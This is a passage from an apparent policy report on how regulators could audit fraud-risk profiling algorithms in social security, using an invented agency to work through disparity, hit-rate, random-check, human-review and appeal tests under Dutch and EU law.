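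An agency could make a variable look necessary by leaving better ones out of the model. For example, irregular working hours will look indispensable if the model contains no monthly income data. The regulator would therefore have to ask which lawful and relevant data the agency left out. It should also remove closely related variables together, since removing one at a time may change nothing.

### Flags and false flags by group

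If group A made up 20% of the recipients and half of the people flagged, that would be a warning sign under the Dutch agreement. The agreement's minimum requirements include a check for demographic parity, according to *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) by TNO, a Dutch research organisation that helped to write the agreement. Demographic parity means that each group's share of the flags roughly matches its share of the population. An agency that finds a significant deviation has to justify it or change its approach.

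The agency can defend the gap by showing that irregular hours account for all of it. The model flags 2,500 of the 10,000 people with irregular hours in each group, or 25%. Weerts calls this kind of comparison conditional demographic parity. Legal scholars generally consider it the closest match to the EU Court of Justice's test for indirect discrimination, if the comparison is set up properly.

Irregular hours explain the gap in this case but don't justify it. An employer that hired more men could defend the difference by showing that they had more work experience only if the job required that experience. The agency's own rerun showed that it can do almost as well without using irregular hours. The hit rates also count against the agency, because irregular hours are half as predictive in group A as in group B. Among flagged people with irregular hours, 10% in group A had an irregularity,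 compared with 20% in group B.

The false-flag rates confirm the problem. People with correct claims are 4.5 times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although 3% of claims are irregular in both groups. The agency knows the 3% figure only if it has checked people at random. Weerts warns that false-flag rates are unreliable when an agency has investigated only the people it suspected. But when irregularities are rare, the ones the agency missed barely change the rate. In group A, the rate would be 11.4% if everyone the model did not flag had a correct claim, and 12.5% if a tenth of them had an irregularity.

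An agency can close the gap without helping anyone, by raising group B's false-flag rate to 11.6%. It would then flag 9,000 correct claimants in group B instead of 2,000. Researchers call this levelling down, and a regulator can catch it by checking the number of false flags as well as the ratio. The agency could also close the gap by setting a higher threshold for group A. If the groups differed by ethnic origin, that would usually be unlawful in the Netherlands, because the agency would be using ethnic origin directly in its decisions. None of the 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed used such corrections, and several were reluctant to.

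### The hit rate against random checks

The agency finds 750 irregularities in 5,000 checks selected by its model, and would expect to find 150 in 5,000 random checks. To find 750 at random, it would have to check 25,000 people, including 24,250 with correct claims. Using the model, it checks only 4,250 people with correct claims. This reduction is the best argument for using the model, and the agency passes the test easily.

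The model passes in both groups, since even group A's 10% is more than three times the random rate. A model can therefore work well and still treat one group much worse than another. The student grant score and staff selection together detected misuse at about ten times the random rate (section 6), but the regulator still found the score discriminatory.

A sample of 1,000 random checks would find about 30 irregularities, which would put the true rate at roughly 2% to 4%. That is more than precise enough to compare the random rate with 15%. The Dutch bill would also require the agency to show from the sample that the variables in the profile predict violations. The MPs cite an accepted norm of 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real link. To meet that norm for a variable that applies to a fifth of claimants and doubles the share of irregular claims from 2.5%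 to 5%, the agency would need roughly 3,000 random checks, about 2,900 of them on people who had done nothing wrong.

Some professionals Weerts interviewed found random checks hard to defend inside their organisations, because inspectors see little point in checking someone who is almost certainly following the rules. The bill allows other statistical methods where random checks are impossible, for example in investigations of criminal behaviour.

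The easiest way to improve a hit rate is to look harder at flagged files. An investigator who expects fraud may record a late form that a colleague doing a random check would ignore. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann recommend mixing random cases with flagged ones and not telling caseworkers which are which. They chose to put this in the explanatory memorandum rather than the bill, partly because they think most of these safeguards already follow from the GDPR.

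### What happens before anyone checks the facts

The regulator would take a sample of flagged cases and check in each file whether a caseworker examined the facts before the agency first changed a payment, claimed a debt or passed the flag to another body. If the agency acted first, the case fails.

Suppose the benefit is worth €320 a month, like Leila's allowance, and the agency stops it for everyone the model flags until someone has looked at their file. In the first month, the agency would withhold €1.36 million from people with correct claims and at most €240,000 from people with incorrect ones. More than half of the wrongly stopped payments would be owed to people in group A. If the agency used the same model but instead sent each flagged person a letter asking for recent payslips, it would pass.

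The record should also show what happens to old flags. The MPs' memorandum warns that a run-in with an official must not become a permanent mark against someone, and agencies would have to decide in advance when to delete data.

An agency can pass a test for human review without properly checking cases, by having a caseworker click "reviewed" before the payment stops. The MPs want agencies to measure how often caseworkers depart from the algorithm. In this example 85% of the flags are false, so caseworkers who confirm half of them can't be checking properly. An agency could also record a stopped payment as a processing delay, so the regulator should look at the dates on which people were paid.

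### How often people contest a decision and win

The 750 hits are findings by the agency's own investigators, and some may be wrong. Suppose 150 people contest the finding against them and 45 win. The agency could report that 6% of its findings were overturned, while a critic could count only the contested findings and report 30%. Neither figure gives the real error rate, because the people who contest may not be typical (section 5).

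The regulator could settle this by having an independent official redo 100 of the 600 uncontested findings. If 20 prove wrong, about 120 of the 600 probably are. Adding the 45 successful challenges gives about 165 wrong findings, which leaves about 585 true hits and lowers the hit rate from 15% to 11.7%. An agency that never rechecks its findings would overstate the model's accuracy and train the next version on the mistakes.

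A low number of challenges is not in itself a good sign. Many of Robodebt's victims did not reply to the letters, and Michigan's agency failed to give proper notice to the people it accused. An agency can also avoid a loss in court by dropping a case before a judge rules, as the Australian department tried to do by cutting Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. The regulator should count every finding that an agency withdraws after a complaint as a loss for the agency.

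### Rights assessments and technical standards

Some methods that public bodies can already use rely more on structured discussion than on measurement. The one closest to the AI Act's required rights assessment comes from a May 2026 note for researchers applying for EU funding, which legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the European Commission's research directorate. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method rates the risk to each fundamental right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to put right. The method does not use numerical scores or average the ratings.

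Averaging the risk ratings would be a mistake. Suppose an assessor rates the invented agency's risk to data protection as low, to private life as medium, to the right to good administration as low and to equal treatment as very high. On a scale of one to four, the average would be two, or "medium", and the summary would hide the very high risk to equal treatment.

The note is advice and says it is not official EU guidance. Most of its research dates from early 2024, and it does not mention the 2026 amendment. Its approach builds on Mantelero (2024), *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, which proposed the main elements of a template. A rights assessment also depends heavily on who carries it out, because two assessors could disagree about whether a fourfold gap in flags is "high" or "very high". ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025),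 which a European civil society group wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the assessment to a simple checklist is tempting and dangerous. That warning also applies to the six tests, because an agency that aims only to pass them may stop asking whether it should score people at all.

Another public method, the Estonian *Algorithmic bias risk management* (2025), acknowledges that organisations may be unable to assess some risks by purely technical means. In the Netherlands, a 2025 study of agencies' selection tools took five safeguards from the data protection regulator as its starting point. NPD, the network of public agencies that commissioned the study, responded in *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026) that automated selection is essential but requires care.

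By October 2026 the European standards bodies had yet to finish most of the technical standards for the AI Act (section 3). They had completed a draft on risk management, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). These standards support the duties for high-risk systems, so an agency could follow all of them and still have to show that its score is not prohibited.

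### A threshold is a choice about values

Under the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. The rule has no legal force in the Netherlands, as Weerts points out, and even in the United States it is not enough to prove discrimination or rule it out.

The rule gives opposite answers for the invented agency, depending on whom the regulator counts. The model leaves 87.5% of group A and 96.9% of group B unflagged. The first figure is 90% of the second, so the model passes. But if the regulator compares the people flagged, group B's rate is only a quarter of group A's, so the model fails. The regulator can't tell from the data which comparison to use. Counting the people who are checked seems right here, because being checked is the burden.

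*Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), a Dutch progress report on profiling, argues more broadly that public bodies often present data-driven profiling as a technical choice when it is really a choice about how the state treats its citizens. Several of the professionals Weerts interviewed thought that developers should not have to make such choices, but felt that organisations sometimes left the choices to them anyway.

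The measures agree in the invented example because both groups have the same share of irregular claims. If group A's share were higher, an imperfect model that found the same proportion of the irregular claims in each group could not also have both equal hit rates and equal false-flag rates (section 6). Someone would then have to decide whether it matters more that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups or that honest people in both groups face the same risk of a check. If a check frightens people or costs them money, equal risk for honest people should probably count for more, since they are the ones harmed by false flags.

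The tests also depend on what the agency counts as an irregularity. If it doesn't separate fraud from mistakes, people who make more mistakes because Dutch is not their first language will look more fraudulent, and every hit rate will appear to confirm it.

### When the data for the tests are missing

A regulator can compare men with women or young people with old, because agencies usually hold data on sex and age. The GDPR treats ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation as sensitive data and generally forbids agencies to process them. The EU's 2026 amendment allows their use to correct bias in high-risk AI (section 3), and the Dutch bill would allow it for simpler algorithms.

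Weerts describes two ways round the problem. Statistics Netherlands can supply data on migration background, as it did for the student grant audit. Researchers at CPB, a Dutch government institute for economic analysis, have also built a tool that lets an agency test an algorithm through a third party without seeing the sensitive data. Neither helps with religion or sexual orientation, because Statistics Netherlands has no data on them. Some agencies use postcode as a rough substitute for migration background, although it blurs differences between people in the same area. Postcode can thus be useful for testing a model even when it would be a proxy if the model used it.

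Outside auditors usually have less data than the agency does. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and health care coverage, to see how restricted access to data affects estimates of the gaps between groups. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* concludes that anonymising data can hide disparities, and that auditors can miss significant ones if their data are structured differently from the live system's. It recommends that organisations publish at least aggregate statistics and also give auditors records on individuals, possibly in a secure environment. Neither simulation used a welfare model, but the table for the invented agency shows the same risk. If the agency published only the last column, it would report a 15% hit rate and a 4.4% false-flag rate, which would hide the difference between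 the groups.

Small groups are also hard to test. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 people from group A and perhaps six irregular claims. A nationality with 300 recipients could be treated very badly before any statistical test detected it. For such groups, complaints and individual files may be the only evidence.

### Testing a calculator

Robodebt would have done well on most of these tests. Its only variable, income, traces directly to a legal condition of the benefit, and there was no other variable to remove and no model to retrain. A comparison of groups would have shown at most that people with unsteady earnings, such as students, received more debts. If the department had counted every debt as a hit, the hit rate would have been 100 percent. Only the last two tests would have revealed a problem, because the software issued debts that no officer had checked and tribunals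 set some of them aside.

The Dutch bill would not have done much better with Robodebt. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann define a risk-profiling algorithm as one that estimates the risk of a violation, or makes or prepares a decision about whom to select. Robodebt's choice of whom to contact might fit that definition, but the bill's tests apply to the selection, not to the amount of the debt.

A calculator needs a different test, which compares its answers with known correct ones. The regulator could take 200 closed files with complete payslips, work out the correct entitlement by hand for each fortnight, and run the software on the same people using only the data it normally receives. Owen's file would have been enough to show the error, because the correct debt was zero and the software would have calculated $5,525. The pass condition should be strict because a fixed legal rule has one right answer,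 and any error that regularly goes against claimants should be enough to stop the system. The regulator should choose the files itself, since the agency could game the test by choosing people with steady earnings.

Two Dutch methods already cover software of this kind. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) contains an audit framework and defines an algorithm as any set of rules that a computer follows automatically. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) is an updated human rights assessment for algorithms that public bodies can also use for systems without AI. It guides discussion among the people who build and use a system. It would probably have prompted someone to ask whether averaging was lawful, but it does not replace checking the calculations.

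### A number, a list or a judgement

Lawmakers could write these tests into law as fixed numbers, as a list of permitted data, or as factors for a regulator to weigh in each case.

A numerical rule is easy to enforce, and agencies know in advance what they must achieve. If flag rates could differ by at most a factor of two, the invented agency's original model would fail, with a factor of four, and the version without irregular hours would pass, with 1.7. But an agency would adjust its model until it just passed. Any single number can also let through a bad system. A rule that a model must find irregularities at three times the rate of random selection would have stopped Rotterdam's model, which found them at about one and a half times that rate, but allowed the discriminatory student grant checks.

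A list of permitted data is easier for claimants to understand, and a regulator can enforce it without statistics. But analysts can derive new variables from listed ones. For example, they can calculate how irregular someone's hours are from the wage data that every means-tested benefit needs, and it is unclear whether a list that permitted wages would also permit this. A regulator also cannot tell from the list whether a permitted variable such as income is working as a proxy. The option in section 8, a short list of forbidden data, has fewer of these problems.

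The European Commission's guidelines require case-by-case judgement, which can take account of things that no number captures, such as whether a check means a letter or a home visit. But it is slow, and it helps other agencies only if the regulator publishes its reasoning. The people Weerts interviewed described weighing proportionality as one of their hardest tasks and wanted to learn from other organisations, but those discussions are usually private. The Dutch MPs cite an evaluation that found the data protection regulator reluctant to explain how the rules apply to specific questions.

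A combination would work better than any of these alone. Lawmakers could forbid a few kinds of data and set numerical thresholds that trigger a duty to explain without deciding the outcome. TNO describes the demographic parity check in the Dutch agreement as roughly this kind of threshold. The regulator would then judge the agency's explanation and publish the result. The Dutch bill would require agencies to publish in the government's Algorithm Register their variables, the gaps between groups and the number of violations found with and without the algorithm. The register is currently incomplete because agencies decide for themselves what to enter.

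The six tests would not satisfy Amnesty International, which wants risk profiling in social security prohibited altogether. A model could pass all of them and still lead to investigations of thousands of people because of what others like them had done. But the tests would force an agency to defend its choices with figures. The invented agency would have to drop irregular hours or explain publicly why 30 more hits, and 980 fewer false flags in group B, justify 950 more false flags in a group it already checks four times as often.
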